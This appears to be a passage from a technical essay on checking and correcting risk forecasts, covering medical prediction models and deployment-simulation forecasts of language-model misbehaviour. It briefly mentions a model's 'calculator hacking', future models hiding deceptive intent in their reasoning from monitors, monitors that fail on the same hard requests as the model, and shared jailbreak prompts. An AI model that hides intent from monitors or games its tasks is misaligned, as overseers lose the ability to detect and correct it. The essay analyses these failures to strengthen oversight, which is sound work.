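The analyst chooses T for temperature scaling, or A and B for Platt scaling, to minimize the negative log-likelihood on data the model did not train on. Neither method can produce a probability above 1, whereas multiplying a 60% risk by 2 would give 120%. For rare events, Platt scaling is almost the same as fitting a slope and intercept on the log scale.

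Temperature scaling has no intercept, so it leaves a probability of 50% unchanged and, for rare events, changes smaller probabilities by larger factors. Suppose a model's predictions are half what they should be. The table compares a temperature of about 1.11, chosen to double a risk of 1 in 1,000, with Platt scaling that doubles the odds (A = 1, B = 0.69).

| Predicted | After temperature scaling | After Platt scaling |
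|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 4.0 in a million | 2.0 in a million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 3.2 in 100,000 | 2.0 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2.0 in 1,000 | 2.0 in 1,000 |
| 1 in 10 | 1.2 in 10 | 1.8 in 10 |
| 6 in 10 | 5.9 in 10 | 7.5 in 10 |

Temperature scaling is even less suitable for a model that outputs rates, because the result depends on the unit of time. Dividing a Delphi-2M logit of −12 by 1.1 triples the daily rate. If the model expressed the same rate per year, the logit would be about −6.1, and dividing it by 1.1 would multiply the rate by only 1.7.

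### Correcting for thinned training data

When a developer has discarded some of the non-events before training, the analyst can often calculate the correction without any new outcomes. If the training sample contains every event but only a random fraction s of the non-events, the predicted odds are 1/s times too high. The prior correction reverses this:

corrected odds = s × predicted odds

corrected p = sp / (sp + 1 − p)

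A prediction of 9.1% has odds of 0.1. Multiplying by s = 0.01 gives corrected odds of 0.001, which is a risk of 0.1%. This correction is Platt scaling with A = 1 and B = log s.

An analyst who doesn't know s can use the share of events in the training sample and in the population it came from. If these are 20% and 0.1%, the odds are 0.25 and about 0.001, so the analyst multiplies the predicted odds by 0.001/0.25, or 0.004. A prediction of 50% becomes about 0.4%. Giving events extra weight in the training loss inflates the odds as thinning does, and the same correction applies.

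The formula requires a random sample of non-events. When adapting MOTOR to particular diseases, Steinberg and colleagues thinned only "low-information" censored cases, a subset of the records that ended without the event. If those were mostly short records, the fraction of records kept would be the wrong correction factor, because rates are estimated from person-time. Suppose 900 event-free records last 0.1 years each and 100 last ten years each. Discarding 90% of the short ones leaves 19% of the records but 93% of the person-time. The estimated rates would be only about 8% too high, and multiplying them by 0.19 would reduce them to about a fifth of their correct values.

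### Results from recent medical models

*Routine laboratory trajectories encode the onset of organ-level complications in cancer* describes a model that particularly needed recalibration. Its training loss gave more weight to rare diagnoses and less to cases the model already predicted well, so its raw outputs weren't probabilities. The researchers also used the highest prediction for any single diagnosis in a group as the risk for the whole group. If someone has a 10% risk of each of two independent diagnoses, the risk of at least one is 19%, but this method gives 10%.

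The researchers fitted Platt scaling to the transformer separately for each of eight groups, and did the same for logistic regression and a decision-tree method. The transformer was then no better calibrated than either, although it ranked patients better in six groups. The largest gain was for myelodysplastic syndromes, a group of bone marrow disorders, with an AUC of 0.71 compared with 0.60 for logistic regression. The calibration evidence for these disorders is weak, however, because the test set contained only 21 positive sequences, or about two per bin.

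*INTERVenE* (Oded and Shahar, 2026) applies temperature scaling to two transformers that predict complications in hospital patients with diabetes. Both models use the first 48 hours of an admission to predict six outcomes through day 14. One makes a single prediction for each outcome. The other generates the rest of the admission step by step, and its prediction for each outcome is the highest risk it assigns at any step. Oded and Shahar fitted a temperature for each outcome on 8,562 admissions and tested it on another 8,562. The table gives the results for the model that generates admissions.

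| Outcome | Share of patients | Temperature | Calibration error before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 12.9% | 1.47 | 0.050 | 0.011 |
| High blood sugar | 26.4% | 1.24 | 0.039 | 0.018 |
| Very high blood sugar | 12.6% | 1.02 | 0.045 | 0.047 |
| Kidney injury | 9.3% | 0.96 | 0.052 | 0.049 |
| Low blood sugar (hypoglycaemia) | 5.8% | 0.78 | 0.117 | 0.091 |
| Very low blood sugar | 2.7% | 0.65 | 0.112 | 0.075 |

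The improvement for death is large, but it is mostly evidence about moderate and high risks. A temperature of 1.47 raises a predicted risk of 1 in 1,000 to 9 in 1,000, and both fall in the lowest of the researchers' ten equal-width bins.

Oded and Shahar label these temperatures inconsistently. A temperature above 1 normally means that a model was over-confident, with probabilities too close to 0 or 1. They follow this convention for the model that makes a single prediction, but for the model that generates admissions, they label temperatures below 1 as over-confident.

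The results for very low blood sugar suggest that the label is reversed rather than the formula. Only 2.7% of patients had this outcome, so predictions that were too low can account for at most 0.027 of the calibration error of 0.112. The rest must come from predictions that were too high, so the average prediction was at least 8.5%. With the usual formula, a temperature of 0.65 lowers a prediction of 10% to 3.4%, which would help. Multiplying by the temperature instead of dividing would raise it to 19%. In the label, "over-confident" may mean that the predicted risks were too high.

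By the same calculation, the average prediction for very low blood sugar after scaling was still at least 4.8%, or 1.8 times the observed share. Oded and Shahar link the remaining error to the outcome's rarity. Rarity can't be the whole explanation, because the single-prediction model had an error of only 0.010 for the same outcome in the same patients before any scaling. A more likely cause is taking the highest risk over many steps, which tends to pick out chance peaks. Platt scaling would probably have worked better than temperature scaling, because its intercept makes the average prediction match the observed share in the fitting data.

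### What a correction cannot repair

Corrections with a positive slope keep everyone in the same order, so they don't change the AUC for a given disease. If a model predicts differences between people that don't exist, the fitted slope will be close to zero and everyone will get about the average rate. The model will then be calibrated but useless for deciding whom to examine. These corrections also adjust equal predictions identically, even if one is high because of poor health and the other because of how a hospital keeps its records.

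A correction factor cannot fix the forecast for an event that the simulation never produces. Suppose a simulated coding tool has no way to delete files. After 200,000 simulated replies without a deletion, OpenAI's smoothing gives a forecast of 0.25 per 100,000. If the real rate is 50 per 100,000, the correction factor is 200. With two million simulated replies, the forecast would be 0.025 and the factor 2,000, so the factor depends on the size of the simulation. The corrected forecast would also stay at 50 even for a later model that deletes files ten times as often.

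Corrections also stop working when the cause of the error changes. A separate correction factor for calculator hacking in GPT-5.4 would be about 21, or 16 after shrinkage with k = 4. OpenAI has since changed the system that generates the simulated replies. If that change removed the error, applying the old factor would make the next forecast at least 16 times too high.

Moving to a new population can have the same effect. In the cancer study, 12% of the sequences in the hospital's own test set were followed by death within two years, compared with 29% in an American hospital database and 22% in a myeloma registry. The researchers tested the model's ranking in both without recalibrating it. If its average prediction had stayed at 12%, deaths would have been 2.4 and 1.8 times as common as predicted. Sicker patients' blood tests probably raised the predictions somewhat, so the actual error may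 have been smaller.

### Testing the corrected forecast

A single correction factor makes the observed-to-expected ratio exactly 1 on the data used to fit it, and fitting a separate factor to each of 20 forecasts makes all 20 match the observed rates. This agreement is automatic, so only new data can show whether the correction works. A factor based on 20 events has a standard error of about 22%. Even if the cause of the error stays the same, the corrected ratio in a new sample with 20 events will typically differ from 1 by about 32%. An analyst who compares several corrections on new data and keeps the best one needs a third dataset for the final test.

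All of a patient's records, or all of a user's conversations, should go into the same set. The cancer study split its data by patient, but its final model averages five versions, and each validation patient was in the training data for four of them. If the researchers fitted Platt scaling to the averaged predictions for these patients, those predictions were probably more accurate than they would be for new patients. The fitted slope would then be too steep, which could help explain why the highest predictions in the test set were slightly too high.

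The best test of a correction to deployment simulation is the next release, because one fault in the simulation can affect many categories at once. A small test of this kind is to multiply each category's GPT-5.4 forecast by the ratio of GPT-5.2's real rate to its simulated rate. This reduces the error for harassment (ratio 1.49) from 1.74 to 1.17 but increases it for sexual content (ratio 0.88) from 1.20 to 1.35.

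### When to repair the cause

Adjusting the output makes sense when the cause is known and constant, as with a thinned training sample or a mistake in the units. It makes less sense for a faulty test environment, because the effect depends on what each model does.

Suppose a browser tool works in only a tenth of simulated conversations, and a model misbehaves in 20 of every 100,000 real replies, always while using the browser. The simulation gives a rate of 2 per 100,000, so the analyst decides to multiply simulated rates by 10. The next model misbehaves just as often with the browser, and in another 20 replies per 100,000 without it. Its real rate is 40, but its simulated rate is 22, which is too low by a factor of 1.8. Multiplying by 10 raises the forecast to 220, which is 5.5 times too high. Fixing the browser tool in the simulation would give the right rate for both models.

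Repair also helps with kinds of misbehaviour that have no history for estimating a correction factor. But it can take a long time, and until it is finished, applying a shrunken factor from the previous release may give the best available forecast. After the repair, the developer should discard the old factor and simulate the current model on its own recent traffic to see whether the predicted rates still need correcting.

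## What a calibration check shows about reliability in deployment

A calibration check can show that a forecast is accurate only to within the sampling error of the counts behind it. In the ChatGPT traffic that Williams and colleagues sampled in March 2026, for example, GPT-5.4's observed rate of violent wrongdoing matched the forecast exactly, at 15.9 per 100,000 replies. The sample contained about 111 such replies, and the forecast was based on about 32 if the simulation had about 200,000 replies. With these counts, the 95% interval for the observed-to-expected ratio runs from about 0.7 to 1.5, so the exact match shows accuracy only to within a factor of about 1.5.

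The analyst should choose the acceptable factor of error before seeing the outcome, based on how large an error would change a decision. The forecast passes only if the whole interval for the ratio lies within that factor. With a factor of two, the forecast for violent wrongdoing passes. The forecast for hate was off by a factor of only 1.55, but it narrowly fails because its interval runs from about 1.15 to 2.1.

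Passing the calibration check in one category is also little evidence that the method will pass in another. Of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4, 15 were within a factor of two of the observed rate, and all but the one for calculator hacking were within a factor of four. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that errors as large as that one limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

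Most decisions depend on more than a calibration check shows. A doctor wants to know about one patient, and a developer wants to know about next month's traffic and failures too rare to have appeared in the test.

### Groups and individuals

Suppose a model predicts 20 cases of a disease per 100,000 people per year for everyone in two towns, each with a million residents.

| Town | Predicted cases | Observed cases | Observed-to-expected ratio |
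|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 50 | 0.25 |
| B | 200 | 350 | 1.75 |
| Both | 400 | 400 | 1.00 |

The predicted total is exactly right, but the prediction is four times too high for town A and much too low for town B. A calibration plot would not show these errors because everyone has the same prediction. All two million people fall in one bin, whose point lies on the diagonal, and a larger sample would only place that point more precisely.

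Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues proposed a stricter standard in *Multicalibration* (2018). The analyst lists groups of people, which may overlap, and requires the model to be calibrated within every group at every level of prediction. A simple procedure can bring a model closer to this standard:

1. Find a group and a prediction level where the average outcome differs from the prediction by more than a set tolerance.
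2. Shift those people's predictions by the difference.
3. Repeat until no such group remains.

The procedure has to end, because each shift reduces the average squared error by at least a fixed amount and that error can't fall below zero. In the example, the procedure would lower the prediction to 5 per 100,000 in town A and raise it to 35 in town B.

The standard is hard to apply to rare events. The original definition sets the tolerance as an absolute difference in probability. With a tolerance of 0.01, a model could predict zero for every disease with a risk below 1% and still pass. Checking low rates requires a tolerance expressed as a ratio, which takes far more data. Estimating a rate of 1 in 100,000 per year within a factor of two takes about 800,000 person-years. For a group that makes up 1% of the population, the whole study would need 80 million person-years. That would take more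 than 40 years with the 1.93 million Danes in the Delphi-2M test, and checking several prediction levels within the group would take longer. For a disease with a rate of 1 in 1,000 per year, one year of Danish data would be enough to estimate the group's rate.

Shmatko and colleagues formally tested for differences between demographic groups, but they compared AUCs, so they checked ranking and not the size of the predicted rates. They also left out age and sex brackets with fewer than six cases, which removed many of the rarest diseases from the comparison.

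Even a multicalibrated model doesn't give a person's one true risk. A 62-year-old woman in town B belongs to many groups with different rates, and the model's predictions can be right on average for every listed group without accounting for whatever makes her unusual. They can also be wrong on average for a group that nobody listed.

A deployment simulation forecasts an average rate across everyone who uses the product. A rate of 10 per 100,000 could mean that all users face about the same small risk, or that the rate is 1 in 100 for a group that supplies 1% of the traffic, such as users who write in a language the model handles badly, and zero for everyone else.

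### Failures rarer than the test can reach

A catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a simulation of one million, but a billion real conversations would contain about 100 such failures. The extrapolation methods described earlier can estimate the rate of such a failure, but the calibration check does not test that estimate, even if predicted and observed rates match perfectly for every category in the observed range.

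Engineers met this problem decades ago in aircraft software. Civil aviation commonly required fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked how much testing would be needed to show that software met this requirement.

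Their argument starts with an observer who has no prior information about the failure rate λ, which amounts to treating every rate as equally plausible. After a time t₀ without failure, the probability density for λ is t₀ exp(−λt₀). The chance of surviving a further time t is exp(−λt) for any given rate, and averaging it over that density gives

P(no failure for a further time t) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

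When t equals t₀, the probability of survival is one half. A thousand hours without failure therefore justify even odds of surviving another thousand. Even odds of surviving a billion hours require a billion hours of testing without failure.

The same calculation can include what developers know from building the system. In its simplest form, prior confidence counts as b imaginary hours of failure-free running, and the formula becomes (b + t₀)/(b + t₀ + t). Someone who wants even odds of surviving a million hours, but can test for only a thousand, needs b to be 999,000. The test then contributes only a thousandth of the confidence, and the rest comes from prior belief. Littlewood and Strigini accept that people can argue about how to represent ignorance, but no reasonable choice closes a gap of several orders of magnitude.

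Fixing a failure found in testing can introduce a new fault. The evidence from before the fix therefore applies only if the fix did no harm, and showing that takes another long test run. This is a particular concern for language models, because retraining to remove one failure can change replies of every kind.

Also in 1993, Butler and Finelli calculated how long testing would take in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. For a failure probability of one in a billion on a ten-hour flight, the average time to failure is about 10 billion hours. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the expected wait for the first failure is 114 years. They found an exception for systems that make few decisions and can be tested much faster than real time. If a system makes one decision a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time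 is 1.3 years.

Chatbots are closer to this exception than flight controls are, because a developer can generate millions of replies in parallel. By the 3/n rule, 30 million replies without a failure would put the rate below 1 in 10 million. Generating that many replies, 150 times as many as in a simulation of 200,000, is expensive but possible.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, revisited their argument and agreed that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible. With such tests, however, the main uncertainty is whether the simulated environment and the method for judging failures can be trusted. A grader that raises one false alarm per 10,000 harmless replies would flag about 3,000 of the 30 million, and people would have to clear each one. The test would also miss any failure that the simulated tools make impossible, however many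 replies it included.

Littlewood and Strigini also say that the lowest failure rate anyone can verify for software depends on the system and on how much evidence can be collected. They reject the common reading that they had set a fixed limit, such as 1 in 10,000. When the evidence falls short, they suggest designing the software's surroundings so that safety doesn't depend on an unproven rate. British guidance for nuclear plants did this by telling designers never to assume that safety software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands, which forced them to add separate protection.

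### Kinds of failure that nobody has listed

A calibration check covers only the categories in the forecast. OpenAI's audit of GPT-5.4's conversations found no other categories, but its detection threshold of 2.86 per 100,000 assumes that the audit never misses a new category that appears at least ten times.

The only evidence for this assumption is the retrospective detection of calculator hacking, the one significant new misbehaviour known to the researchers in the ChatGPT releases they studied. One success in one attempt is consistent, at the usual 95% level, with a recall as low as 5%. If the true recall were 50%, the chance of missing a new kind of misbehaviour at the threshold rate would rise from 0.5% to about 50%. Auditing more conversations would not necessarily help, because an audit may miss even a frequent behaviour if it does not classify that behaviour as a problem.

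A developer could measure recall by planting kinds of misbehaviour that the auditing system has no description of, at realistic rates, and counting how many it finds. At 95% confidence, finding all of 20 planted kinds would show that recall is above 86%, and finding all of 59 would show that it is above 95%. The planted kinds would have to be as hard to notice as real ones, which is difficult to arrange.

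Some misbehaviour is also visible only in the model's reasoning. Williams and colleagues note that detecting deception often depends on reasoning that shows the model's intent. Future models may reason less legibly, skip important steps or learn to hide their intent. The measured rate of deception could then fall while the real rate stayed the same or rose. If detection worsened equally in the simulation and in real use, the forecast would still match the measured rate.

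Rare kinds of misbehaviour can also add up. Suppose there are ten unlisted kinds, each with a rate of 1 per 100,000 replies. In a sample of 700,000 replies, each has an 83% chance of appearing fewer than ten times, which is too few for the recall assumption to cover. Together they occur in 10 of every 100,000 replies, more often than each of five of the 20 tracked categories. Ordinary software has a similar pattern. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults caused an error only once in every 5,000 years of running.

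### New tools, new users and attackers

An observed rate describes a product in a particular setting. Littlewood and Strigini note that the reliability of the same operating system varied greatly between sites, and that nobody knew how to convert the rate measured at one site into a rate for another. The earlier comparisons between old public chats and recent traffic show how much a language model's observed rate can depend on the choice of conversations.

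New tools are a harder case than gradual change. If a developer gives a chatbot access to users' email, old conversations will contain hardly any requests that lead it to send a message. Resampling those conversations more often, or oversampling the risky ones, can't supply the missing situations. Williams and colleagues say their results are not evidence of robustness to such sudden changes in what a model can do.

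Attackers make the forecast wrong in a different way, because they choose requests that target the model's weaknesses. Old conversations contain the tricks that worked on the previous model. Suppose the forecast for some disallowed content is 10 per 100,000, which is correct for the traffic it describes. After release, someone finds a prompt that works half the time and shares it online, and soon one message in 1,000 uses it. That adds 50 cases per 100,000, which brings the total to six times the forecast.

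A good record over several releases is limited evidence that the next forecast will be accurate. If an observer starts with no view about how often a method succeeds and sees n successes in n attempts, the expected chance of success on the next attempt is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Littlewood and Strigini use this formula for companies that claim their development method always produces reliable software. After accurate forecasts for three releases in a row, the formula gives an 80% chance of an accurate forecast for the fourth, provided the fourth release resembles the first three.

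### Failures that come together

A correct average rate is little help in predicting how many failures will happen at once. Suppose a chatbot writes 10 million replies a day and, over a year, averages 10 bad replies per 100,000. That could mean about 1,000 bad replies every day, or none for 364 days and then 365,000 in one day after a faulty change to the model's instructions. A team that can review 2,000 replies a day could handle only the first case.

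A two-week check would probably mislead in the second case. It has a 96% chance of missing the bad day, in which case the observed rate is zero. If it includes the bad day, the observed rate is 26 times the yearly average. Neither result is close to the forecast, even though the forecast is right for the full year.

Clustering also weakens safeguards that appear independent. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 of 1,000 replies and a monitor misses 1 bad reply in 100. If these failures were independent, a bad reply would get past the monitor once in 100,000 replies. But the same requests may be difficult for both the model and the monitor. If all the model's failures come from the hardest 1% of requests, and the monitor misses half of the failures there, a bad reply gets through once in 2,000 replies, which is 50 times as often. The monitor can still have an average miss rate of 1 in 100 over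 all requests.

Littlewood and Strigini describe experiments that found this kind of dependence in ordinary software. Separate teams wrote versions of the same program, so that one version could correct another's mistakes. Reliability improved, but by much less than it would have if the versions had failed independently. The teams made similar errors, and some inputs were harder for all the teams. Developers should therefore measure how often a bad reply gets past the whole system instead of multiplying the separate rates.

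Deployment simulation regenerates each reply separately, so it can miss mistakes that spread between agents. If several agents share files or messages, one agent's mistake can become an input for the others. A simulation that runs each agent alone might correctly estimate how often the first mistake occurs but include none of the later mistakes it causes. Testing for these requires running the agents together and counting failures per group as well as per reply.

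### Predictions that change the outcome

Acting on an accurate forecast can still cause harm. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example about radiotherapy for people with advanced cancer. To reduce overtreatment, a hospital gives radiotherapy only to patients with a good predicted chance of surviving six months. The model correctly predicts shorter survival for patients with fast-growing tumours. But those are the tumours that respond to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds treatment from the patients who would have benefited.

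The table adds invented survival rates to the example, with equal numbers of patients in each group.

| Tumour | Predicted survival | Observed when everyone was treated | Observed after using the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Fast-growing | 40% | 40% | 20% |

Survival for patients with fast-growing tumours has halved, but the model's AUC has risen from 0.60 to 0.71 because survival now differs more between the two groups. A hospital that monitored only discrimination would conclude that the model was working better. In simulations that did not assume extreme treatment effects, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful cases in which the AUC rose by more than 0.1.

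However, the model would fail a calibration check with enough patients, because it predicted 40% survival for fast-growing tumours and only 20% survived. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove a more general result for a simple setting, in which the hospital previously treated everyone or no one and the model uses one binary feature to decide who gets treatment. If the model is calibrated both before and after its introduction, then either nobody's treatment changed or it changed only where treatment has no effect. So in this setting, a model that helps or harms patients can't stay perfectly calibrated.

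A failed calibration check therefore shows that outcomes changed, but not whether they changed for the better. Suppose a model correctly predicts a 20% risk of a heart attack for untreated patients, and doctors respond by prescribing a drug that halves the risk. The observed-to-expected ratio falls to 0.5, as it did for survival in the radiotherapy example, but here it means that doctors prevented heart attacks by acting on the predictions. Withdrawing the model for inaccuracy would be a mistake.

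Recalibration can also hide harm. If the hospital in the first example refits its model to the new data, the model will predict 20% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours. The hospital will keep withholding radiotherapy, 20% of those patients will survive, and the model will pass every later check. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a similar risk for ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. If a hospital stops offering ECMO to a group with less than a 10% predicted chance of survival, the group's survival may fall further. Doctors may also never learn that improvements in the technology would have made the treatment worthwhile.

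A prediction can keep people from learning whether it was correct, even when it doesn't change the outcome. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* distinguishes predictions that change the outcome from those that change only how it comes about. If doctors withdraw treatment from a patient who would have died anyway, the death appears to confirm the prediction, but nobody can tell whether the patient would have survived with treatment.

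Comparing patient outcomes with and without the model tests its benefit directly. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend cluster randomized trials, which give the model to some randomly chosen doctors or clinics and not to others. A before-and-after comparison is easier, but other changes in care can distort it. They also point out that American and European regulators plan to monitor medical AI mainly by its predictive performance, which would not have protected the radiotherapy patients.

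Delphi-2M has not faced this problem in the published tests because nobody was using its predictions to treat the participants. Shmatko and colleagues suggest that similar models could help choose people for screening. Screening finds some diseases earlier, so recorded cases would probably rise among those invited, and the model would appear to under-predict. The researchers also warn against treating the model's learned associations as causes. A good forecast may also add little to existing tests. For diabetes, Delphi-2M ranked people less well than HbA1c, a routine blood test.

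Safety forecasts for language models can change the outcomes they predict, usually for the better. If a simulation predicts 50 harmful replies per 100,000 and the developer responds by retraining the model until the real rate is 5, the forecast is ten times too high because the developer acted on it. To check the method's accuracy, the developer has to simulate the final version and compare that forecast with the rate in real use.

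### The case for publishing forecasts

Calibration checks are still useful despite these limits, because the usual alternatives are weaker on the same questions. A pass rate on a set of difficult prompts does not predict any particular rate in ordinary use, so data collected after release cannot contradict it. Such data can show that a forecast was wrong, as happened with calculator hacking, where the error led researchers to look for differences between the simulated and live systems. Williams and colleagues describe this approach as turning evaluation into a "checkable forecast".

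Aviation's software standard was instead based on good development practices. It set no numerical failure rates because no method could estimate them with enough confidence. Littlewood and Strigini objected that software still had to meet an extreme requirement, but was certified by a method that couldn't show whether it did. By 2011, some engineers were citing the limits of testing as a reason to keep that system. Others whom the two respected thought that assigning probabilities to design faults encouraged self-deception. Littlewood and Strigini answered that any claim about which practices make software safer is also a claim about how often it will fail, so the dispute can't be settled without probabilities.

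They were also disappointed by how little evidence the industry had collected in 20 years about which practices worked, and partly blamed commercial secrecy. Developers could collect such evidence for language models by publishing forecasts, but only if they also publish the outcomes, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.4 but not for GPT-5.5.

### What to report and when to check again

A report of a calibration check should let a reader reconstruct the narrow claim and see where it stops. It should state:

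- the definition of the event, the unit of exposure, and which people or traffic the sample left out;
- the model version, its instructions and tools, the date of the forecast, and any later changes to the forecast;
- the number of events and the exposure behind both the forecast and the outcome, because a rate alone hides how few events there may have been;
- the observed-to-expected ratio with its interval, and the factor that the analyst had chosen as acceptable;
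- the grader's sensitivity and false alarm rate, and how many human labels they rest on;
- the same scores for a simple baseline, such as the previous rates;
- results for important groups, including a list of groups with too few events to judge;
- the lowest rate the sample could detect, and the measured recall of any search for new kinds of failure;
- how events clustered by user, day and cause;
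- any decisions that people made because of the forecast.

A pass should also have an expiry date. Some changes make a new check necessary even if the observed rates look normal.

| Change | What to check again |
|---|---|
| New model version or retraining | All forecasts, using the final version |
| New tool, or access to new data | Categories the tool could affect, with new test conversations that use it |
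| New instructions or safeguards | Simulated and real rates on the same recent traffic |
| New grader, or an update to the model behind it | Old and new graders on the same labelled replies |
| New country, customer group or recording system | Rates within the new population, before anyone relies on them |
| A shared attack or a new kind of failure | The list of categories, and earlier samples for missed cases |
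| Doctors or developers begin acting on the forecasts | Outcomes with and without the forecasts |

Between these events, the analyst can monitor weekly counts and investigate when one crosses a limit that allows for ordinary variation in the rate. Suppose the forecast is 10 per 100,000 and the analyst grades 200,000 replies a week, so the expected count is 20. Under a Poisson distribution, a count of 34 or more would occur by chance about once in 370 weeks. If the underlying rate varies from week to week with a standard deviation of half its mean, as in the earlier negative binomial example, a count that high would occur about once in nine weeks, and staff would soon learn to ignore the alarm. To keep false alarms to about one in 370 weeks, the analyst would have to raise the limit to about 63. A lasting doubling of the rate, to 40 expected events a week, could then go unnoticed for many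 weeks unless the analyst also checks the total over longer periods.
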